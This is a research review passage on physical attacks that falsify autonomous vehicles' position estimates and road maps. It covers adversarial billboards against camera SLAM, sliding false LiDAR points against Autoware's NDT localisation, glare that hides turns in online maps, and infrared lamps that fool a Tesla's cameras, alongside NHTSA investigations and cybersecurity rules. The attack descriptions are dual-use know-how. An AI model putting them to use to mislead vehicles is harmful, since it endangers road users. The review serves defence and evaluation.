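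The car must recognise an upcoming junction early enough to slow down and look around. Brand and colleagues drew one line across the street where this preparation may begin and another, closer to the junction, beyond which it is too late. They then searched for a billboard pattern that makes the estimated position lag behind the true one. When the car reached the first line, its estimated position was about 17 metres behind. By the time the estimated position reached the first line, the car had passed the second, so it would have driven straight on.

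The software fitted a straight line to the current estimate and the seven before it to smooth out errors that differ from image to image, but this does not remove a lag that all eight share. Black, white and random patterns on the same billboard did not delay the estimate enough for the vehicle to miss the turn. Most of the physical studies had weaker controls.

Brand and colleagues inferred the missed turn from 40 test images and did not simulate the drive. The lack of simulation matters less here than in other tests, because the false position could not affect the steering before the turn, so the camera would have seen the same street. A bigger weakness is the network's error without an attack, which averaged 30 metres. That is more than the lag that caused the missed turn, so such a system might miss some turns even when it is not attacked.

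| Test | Vehicle | Source of the false position | Did the vehicle steer by it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Small robot | Pattern on a bin, ORB-SLAM3 | Yes | Turned towards the wall |
| Xu and colleagues | Small robot | Projected tree, ORB-SLAM3 | Yes | Hit a wall |
| Nemcovsky and colleagues | Simulated drone | Large patch, learned odometry | Yes | Slightly larger error than without the patch |
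| Ebine and colleagues | Simulated drone | Moving video, ORB-SLAM3 | Yes | Steered into the floor |
| Brand and colleagues | Simulated car | Billboard, single-image network | No, inferred from images | Missed turn |

No full-size car in these studies steered by a spoofed visual SLAM estimate. The infrared experiment with the Lincoln showed an effect only on the SLAM path. The robot experiments show that a false SLAM position can change a vehicle's course when nothing else corrects it. A car has more sensors than these robots, but it also travels faster and has less room for error in proportion to its speed.

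### A simulated car with a false LiDAR position

The most detailed test of the whole chain for a car used LiDAR. Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulator for *Understanding the Mechanisms Behind NDT-Based Localization Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Driving* (2025). Autoware finds the car's position by fitting each LiDAR scan to a stored map with the normal distributions transform (NDT), which divides the map into small boxes and describes the points in each box by a bell curve. NDT then moves the scan until its points best fit the curves.

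NDT starts each fit from the previous position and ignores scan points that have no map points nearby. False points in the middle of an empty road therefore have no effect, but false points that start on a real wall and slide slowly away from it shift the position estimate with them, because each fit starts from a position that is already slightly wrong. For the same reason, the error can persist after the false points stop. A false visual keypoint that enters the SLAM map causes similar errors.

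Tanaka and colleagues first tested a car waiting at a traffic light. They moved a copied piece of wall, or a pair of poles, at 0.1 metres per second and averaged the largest error over five runs. Autoware rejects a fit whose score falls below a threshold, which capped the error.

| Scene | LiDAR alone | With inertial data and vehicle speed |
|---|---|---|
| Tall buildings | 9.0 m | 7.0 m |
| Low buildings | 23.9 m | 7.1 m |
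| Rural road with a cottage | 13.4 m | 12.3 m |
| Rural road with two poles | 8.7 m | 8.7 m |

Fusion cut the largest error by more than two thirds but made no real difference on the road with two poles. The speed data correctly showed that the car was standing still, yet its fused position moved by at least 7 metres, which takes about 70 seconds at that rate. The software evidently accepted each small step. A check on the total movement since the car stopped would easily have found the contradiction.

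They then let the car drive through junctions in the scene with tall buildings, on a map for left-hand traffic and at up to 36 km/h. Each time, the false position was ahead of the true one.

- In a right turn, an error of 4.9 metres made the car turn too early. It entered the opposing lane and continued to its goal, reaching 27 km/h.
- In a left turn, an error of 6.4 metres took the car onto the pavement. Its LiDAR then detected guardrails and plants, and the car stopped before hitting them.
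- In both turns, the software placed the car beyond the stop line, so it treated the traffic light as already passed and did not stop for it.

These were errors along the road, which engineers usually consider less critical than sideways errors. *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* notes that the limit for errors along the road is typically much larger. At a junction, however, the two matter equally, because a car that starts its turn 5 metres early ends up 5 metres to the side on the new road. For this reason, Reid and colleagues set the same limit of 0.29 metres for both kinds of error on local streets, while on freeways they allow 1.40 metres along the road.

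Once the fused position is wrong, the planner receives the same kind of error whichever sensor caused it, so a visual SLAM error of 5 metres at the same junction could lead to the same manoeuvre as in the test. The test does not show that a camera attack could produce such an error in Autoware, where LiDAR normally supplies the position. Tanaka and colleagues suggest camera localisation as a defence. They mention an Autoware method that compares painted lane markings with the stored map, and say that researchers still need to study how a car behaves when its camera and LiDAR positions disagree.

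### When the camera draws the map

Some cars build a road map as they drive instead of relying on a stored one. A neural network uses images from cameras all around the car to map the road edges, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings, and the planner chooses a path on that map. An attack on this network changes the mapped road around the car but not the car's position estimate.

Lou, Xu and colleagues found in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) that online map construction networks tend to draw the left and right road edges as mirror images. Only 24 per cent of the training images showed forks, merges or other places where the two edges differ. If something hides the start of a side road, the network may copy the straight edge from the opposite side and leave out the turn.

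They took 100 such scenes from nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, and simulated either the glare of a 3,000-lumen torch or a printed board at the roadside. A planner then searched for paths on the resulting maps. The first row of the table comes from attacks that hide a turn, and the second from attacks that make the road edge seem to turn too early.

| Share of scenes | No attack | Torch, best of randomly tried places | Torch, chosen by the method | Printed board, chosen by the method |
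|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path to at least one goal | 27% | 34% | 44% | 44% |
| A planned path crosses the real road edge | 10% | 22% | 27% | 21% |

The failures in the two rows have different consequences. A car without a path to its goal can stop or take another route, which delays it. A path across the road edge can cause a crash. Placing a torch at the best of several randomly tried places produced 12 of the 17 percentage points by which these unsafe paths increased, so the method for choosing the place added fairly little. In another test, the network drew a straight road when a passing vehicle hid the start of the turn.

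Lou and colleagues ran the planner on single images. A moving car draws a new map several times a second and can correct a bad path when the glare leaves the view, and they acknowledge that the effect fades once the car has passed. They also tested a real car in eight scenes. The turn was missing from the map in all eight scenes with the torch, in seven with the printed board, and in one with no attack. Making the road edge seem to turn early worked in only three scenes with the torch and two with the board. In these tests, they checked the map but did not let the car drive by it.

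An attack with a roadside light also raised the average deviation of VAD from 0.77 to 3.71 metres. VAD is an end-to-end model that predicts the car's path for the next three seconds. A system without an explicit SLAM position can therefore also plan a wrong path.

### What stops an error and what enlarges it

Lane detection is the most direct correction for a sideways error, because it measures the distance to the painted lines without using the stored position. Suppose lane detection adds a third estimate, with a σ of 0.1 metres, to the fusion example. The false camera position differs from the lane estimate by 0.9 metres, more than the 0.42 metres that the gate between them allows. The largest false offset that passes both gates would move the fused position by 0.20 metres, which is within even the local-street limit.

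This works only if the attack does not also mislead lane detection, which may use the same camera. It also helps little against position errors along the road, since a continuous line looks the same 5 metres further on. Many junctions have no lines through them, and the car that Tanaka and colleagues simulated went wrong at one of these.

Obstacle avoidance acts later, when the car is already on a wrong path. It stopped the simulated car on the pavement, but it did not stop the car from entering an empty opposing lane or passing a traffic light, because neither put a solid object in its way. Zhang and colleagues similarly predict that attacks on camera SLAM usually cause drift, and cause a collision only if the vehicle has no obstacle avoidance. They also write that the error reaches the fused position when LiDAR dominates the fusion. This must be a slip, since a false camera estimate gets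 through only when the camera dominates.

A planner can reject positions that make no physical sense. In an open-loop corridor run by Chen and colleagues, the estimated position was up to 19 metres from the true one and outside the building, an error that a comparison with the floor plan would have exposed. Such checks catch large jumps but miss slow drift. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that software that monitors the planner and the controls works best against large or lasting deviations.

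Some errors grow as they pass through the software. Many systems use the car's estimated position and heading to convert the positions of other road users into map coordinates. With the 2.4-degree heading error from the earlier drift example, a vehicle 50 metres ahead appears 2.1 metres to the side of its true position, so the software may assign it to the neighbouring lane. Zhang and colleagues tested how such errors spread by shifting the car's own position by less than a metre in nuScenes recordings. In the case they show, the software correctly detected and tracked another vehicle but then predicted that it would accelerate towards the car. A real planner might brake hard in response. The researchers present this as a proof of concept and do not report how often it happens.

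Fusion and tracking smooth out a false estimate that appears in a single frame, so an attack usually has to persist over many frames to change the car's path. A billboard that the car passes in two seconds has little time to do this. A pattern near a junction needs less time, because the planner makes one decision there that it cannot easily reverse.

A driver can correct what the software misses. In the drift example, the car moves sideways by about 0.17 metres per second and would reach the line after 5 seconds. If the driver notices a deviation of 0.3 metres and needs another 2 seconds to steer, the car is still 0.24 metres from the line by then. The same driver would have less time if the fused position jumped by 0.81 metres at once, because the car would steer to compensate within a few seconds.

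The driver's duty depends on the level of automation. On the standard scale, as described by Reid and colleagues, a driver must be ready to take over at once at level 2 and within a set time at level 3. At level 4, the car handles all driving within its permitted area and weather, so there may be nobody watching. Synced (2021) published the *Drift with Devil* team's advice that companies testing cars without safety drivers bring them back. The team also proposed detecting false satellite signals, checking the position against the lane lines in the camera image, and making an emergency stop when the two disagree. It had contacted 29 companies before publication, of which 17 had begun to investigate and one was working on a fix.

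## What road reports, product tests and surveys show

The closed-loop tests of false camera positions used small robots and simulators. Evidence on customers' cars comes from crash investigations, tests of finished products, and surveys. Most of it is about whether the cameras detected an object or a traffic light, and very little is about the car's estimate of its own position.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

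In July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was still investigating crashes linked to poor camera visibility in Tesla cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras to sense the road and that a person must supervise. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

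By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

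Such a warning comes too late to be useful. At 100 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 97 metres to stop. Without braking, the car would cover that distance in 3.5 seconds.

Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when the camera images become too poor. It started working on an update to this software in June 2024. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

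On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and adds six incidents for review. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes this stage as often the last before a recall.

NHTSA then asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July. It asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how much longer it takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise. It also asked for the distance driven in each mode, which is needed to calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the US site Electrek, gives 12 August 2026 as the deadline for Tesla's reply.

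Three other NHTSA cases concern the same company.

| Case | Subject | Finding or status |
|---|---|---|
| EA22002 | Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system | Closed after a recall for insufficient controls against driver misuse |
| PE25012 | Traffic violations with FSD, mostly at intersections | Opened in 2025 |
| AQ25002 | Late crash reports from Tesla | Opened in 2025 |
| EA26002 | FSD in glare, fog and dust | Engineering analysis, open in July 2026 |

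The Autopilot recall, number 23V838, is the only recall among these cases. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision. It did not attribute the recall to poor camera images or wrong position estimates.

### Why missing reports of spoofing are weak evidence

NHTSA does not attribute any crash in these findings to a wrong position estimate or to spoofing. The review of sensor attacks by Zhang and colleagues also describes no confirmed case of spoofed visual localisation on a public road. But one regulator's files on one car maker and a review of research papers cannot rule out that such an attack has happened.

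Reports of even ordinary crashes can be late or incomplete. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024. It also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA (2025) opened its audit of late reports partly to find out whether any reports were still missing. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The NHTSA list of complaints behind the 2026 analysis is empty, so it adds no reports from drivers.

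The records that could reveal a spoofed position are mostly private. For each crash, NHTSA asks Tesla for the event recorder data, the car's internal network logs, video and the planned path. An investigator looking for spoofing would also need the software's position estimate over time and an independent reference, such as wheel speed. NHTSA does not ask for the position estimate by name, though the network logs may contain it. A lamp or poster that caused a position error could be gone before anyone inspects the site.

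To an outside observer, a spoofed position can also look like an ordinary fault. In the simulation by Tanaka and colleagues, a car ignored a traffic light because its software placed it beyond the stop line. On a real road, a witness would report that the car ran a red light. In its 2025 investigation, NHTSA sorts cases by type of traffic violation, and a missed light, a planning error or a wrong position could all cause the same violation.

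A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have happened. If 50 attacks had taken place and investigators had a 1 per cent chance of recognising and reporting each one, the chance that none would have been reported is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent.

### Infrared light and a Tesla Model 3

Wang and colleagues, who put infrared lamps in a car park to disturb SLAM, also ran separate tests on a Tesla Model 3. They first built infrared lamps into a model traffic light about 31 centimetres long. People could not see the infrared light, but the Tesla displayed a red signal, and at the highest lamp power it also displayed a stop line. This worked from farther away as the power increased, up to about 10 metres.

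At that distance, the effect matters mainly in slow traffic. A car braking at 3 m/s² can stop within 10 metres only from about 28 km/h or less, and at 50 km/h it covers that distance in 0.7 seconds. The car displayed the false signal, but the paper does not report a test of whether it braked. The team attributes the result partly to a missing size check, since the Tesla accepted a traffic light much smaller than a real one.

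In further tests they aimed infrared light at the three forward cameras behind the windscreen.

| Cameras affected | What the car displayed | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Two forward cameras blinded, lamps on a drone aimed at the third | Two vehicles and a pedestrian, although only one vehicle was there | None |
| All three forward cameras blinded | – | Yes |
| Left side camera blinded | – | Yes |

With two forward cameras disabled, the software had only the third left and did not warn the driver. A system that warns only when every forward camera fails protects against a total loss of view but not against false information from the last working camera. The side camera had no backup, which may explain why blinding it alone triggered a warning.

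These results show that a production car accepted false camera input without alerting its driver. They apply to one model running software from 2021 or earlier, and Tesla has since changed its sensors and software.

The team recorded which objects and signals the Tesla displayed but did not measure where the car placed itself, so these results are not evidence about localisation. Either the display or the position estimate can be wrong without the other, for example when a false red light appears but the position estimate stays correct. The SLAM errors came from the car-park experiment, which used a different car. Together, the two results do not show that infrared light makes a Tesla lose its position.

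### Later tests of cars on sale

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) started from 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. The team used the front camera of a 2023 Model 3 to film a car whose emergency lights were off for 15 seconds and flashing for another 15. They ran four publicly available object detectors on the video. The detectors recognised the car with a steady confidence above 0.9 while the lights were off, but the confidence fluctuated once the lights were flashing, and in three of the detectors it sometimes fell below 0.4. The effect was strongest in the dark.

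Feldman and colleagues showed that the flashing affects images from a real car camera, but they had no access to Tesla's own detector, so they could not show that the flashing caused the crashes. They also note that investigators had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause. They consider the same lights both as an accidental hazard and as a tool for an attacker.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks that hide traffic signs from a camera. They tried the attacks on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, using four car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They computed each attack pattern on a public detector because the cars' own software is closed. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, public detector and car, 28 had no effect. The overall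 success rate was about 7 per cent, compared with an average of 52 per cent in the original papers.

One car's sign recognition was an exception to these failures, as an attack on it could succeed every time. In one such case, the original paper had reported a success rate below 20 per cent. Results on public software can therefore overstate or understate how well an attack works on a particular product.

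The team traced much of the difference to memory. Once these cars detect a sign, they remember it until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack works with a probability of 0.9 at each, independently of the others, it hides the sign all the way with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. To show the car a sign that does not exist, an attack has to succeed only once. With a probability of 0.1 at each of the 20 moments, it succeeds at least once in 88 per cent of cases.

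A SLAM map also keeps accepted points, so attacks that add stable false points may persist better in a product than attacks that hide real ones. The product tests above did not check this because none measured a position estimate. Outsiders would have to infer that estimate, for example by comparing the car's position in its lane with readings from a precise satellite receiver over many runs.

### What the surveys count

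Zhang and colleagues examined which laboratory attacks could change what a vehicle does. They selected 121 papers published between 2015 and 2025 and drew a graph for each attack, leading from the physical attack through errors in the car's software to a consequence such as braking or a collision. Each step has a condition, for example that the attacked sensor dominates sensor fusion.

The graph also includes ratings of each error's precision (how well the attacker controls the error), continuity (how many frames it lasts) and intensity (how far it exceeds ordinary faults). An attack that works in fewer than 90 per cent of frames cannot get the highest rating for continuity. Two experts drew each graph independently and then resolved their disagreements.

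The whole chain matters because tracking and prediction may make a car brake for a false vehicle that isn't directly ahead. An attacker could make a car brake by using false LiDAR points to create a vehicle directly ahead, but convincing false points are hard to produce at close range. A false vehicle further away is easier to create. If it seems to move, the car's software may track it, predict that it will cross the car's path, and brake.

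Localisation from camera images takes up a small part of the review. The table of attacks has 12 rows for patterns and light aimed at cameras, with 27 papers in total. The row for camera-based localisation has three of them:

- the work of Davidson and colleagues on drones that followed a moving light
- the billboard experiments of Chen and colleagues
- the attack by Lou and colleagues on road maps that a car draws as it drives

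Only the billboard study concerns visual SLAM in the strict sense. The row leaves out SLAMTricker and the moving video of Ebine and colleagues, but the count would be small even with them. Five entries cover attacks on the position estimate through LiDAR, and three cover false satellite signals.

Of the gaps the review names, the lack of tests with sensor fusion is the most relevant to cars. Another is that researchers often connect a few public programs and treat the result as equivalent to a real car. Apollo, for example, uses its neural network for predicting other vehicles' paths only when a vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings, so an attack on that network would have no effect in other situations. Attacks on ORB-SLAM3 may be limited in the same way, since a car may use camera SLAM only when satellite reception fails.

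The review also lists 12 attacks that researchers have barely explored. Two directly involve position errors, through satellite signals and inertial sensors, but none specifically targets localisation from camera images. The review relies on structured judgement. Fifteen researchers checked its graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90 per cent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points. Only 53 per cent approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty. These ratings show that the graphs describe the papers faithfully, but a road test would still be needed to show whether they predict what a car does.

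Two surveys from 2026 describe weaknesses in sensor fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, found that perception attacks on both single and fused sensors still lack comprehensive evaluation in changing real-world surroundings. They simulated a combined infrared and LiDAR attack to show that fusion can fail. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, reviewed more than 500 papers on robots, vehicles and other physical AI systems and listed the fragility of sensor fusion among the overlooked problems. These surveys depend on published papers, and researchers rarely publish attacks that failed, so the number of successful attacks in a survey is a poor guide to how often one would work on the road.

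### What security rules require of sensors

The main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity is UN Regulation No. 155, which came into force in January 2021. The European Union has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer must first obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management, valid for at most three years. For each vehicle type, it must then assess the risks, protect the critical parts and test whether the protection works.

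An annex to the regulation lists threats that manufacturers have to consider. They include false messages, such as fake satellite positioning signals, and the replacement of a sensor with an unauthorised one. Another is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example by using a magnet to disturb a sensor on the gearbox.

These rules clearly cover camera data that an intruder changes inside the car, but it is less certain that they cover a billboard or a projected picture. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and these images leave the camera and its wiring untouched. A manufacturer could treat the problem as manipulation of what a sensor collects, or as a weakness of the driving software that belongs under other safety rules. The regulation also sets no limit on a car's position error under attack, so approval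 does not show that a car resists the attacks in the earlier sections.

Its monitoring duties could improve the evidence. Manufacturers must detect attacks on their vehicles, be able to analyse them afterwards, and report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. These reports do not go to the public, so a confirmed case could be missing from the research literature.

The United States does not apply the UN regulation. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) lists camera blinding, altered road signs and false satellite signals as risks that manufacturers should consider, but the guidance is voluntary. When Feldman and colleagues reported their findings to Tesla, the company replied that adversarial changes to the environment were outside its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report security flaws.

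US defect law may cover more than the voluntary guidance because it applies whether or not there is an attacker. The alleged defect in the FSD investigation is that the car fails to detect degraded vision and warn its driver. A lamp deliberately aimed at the camera could expose the same defect as the evening sun.
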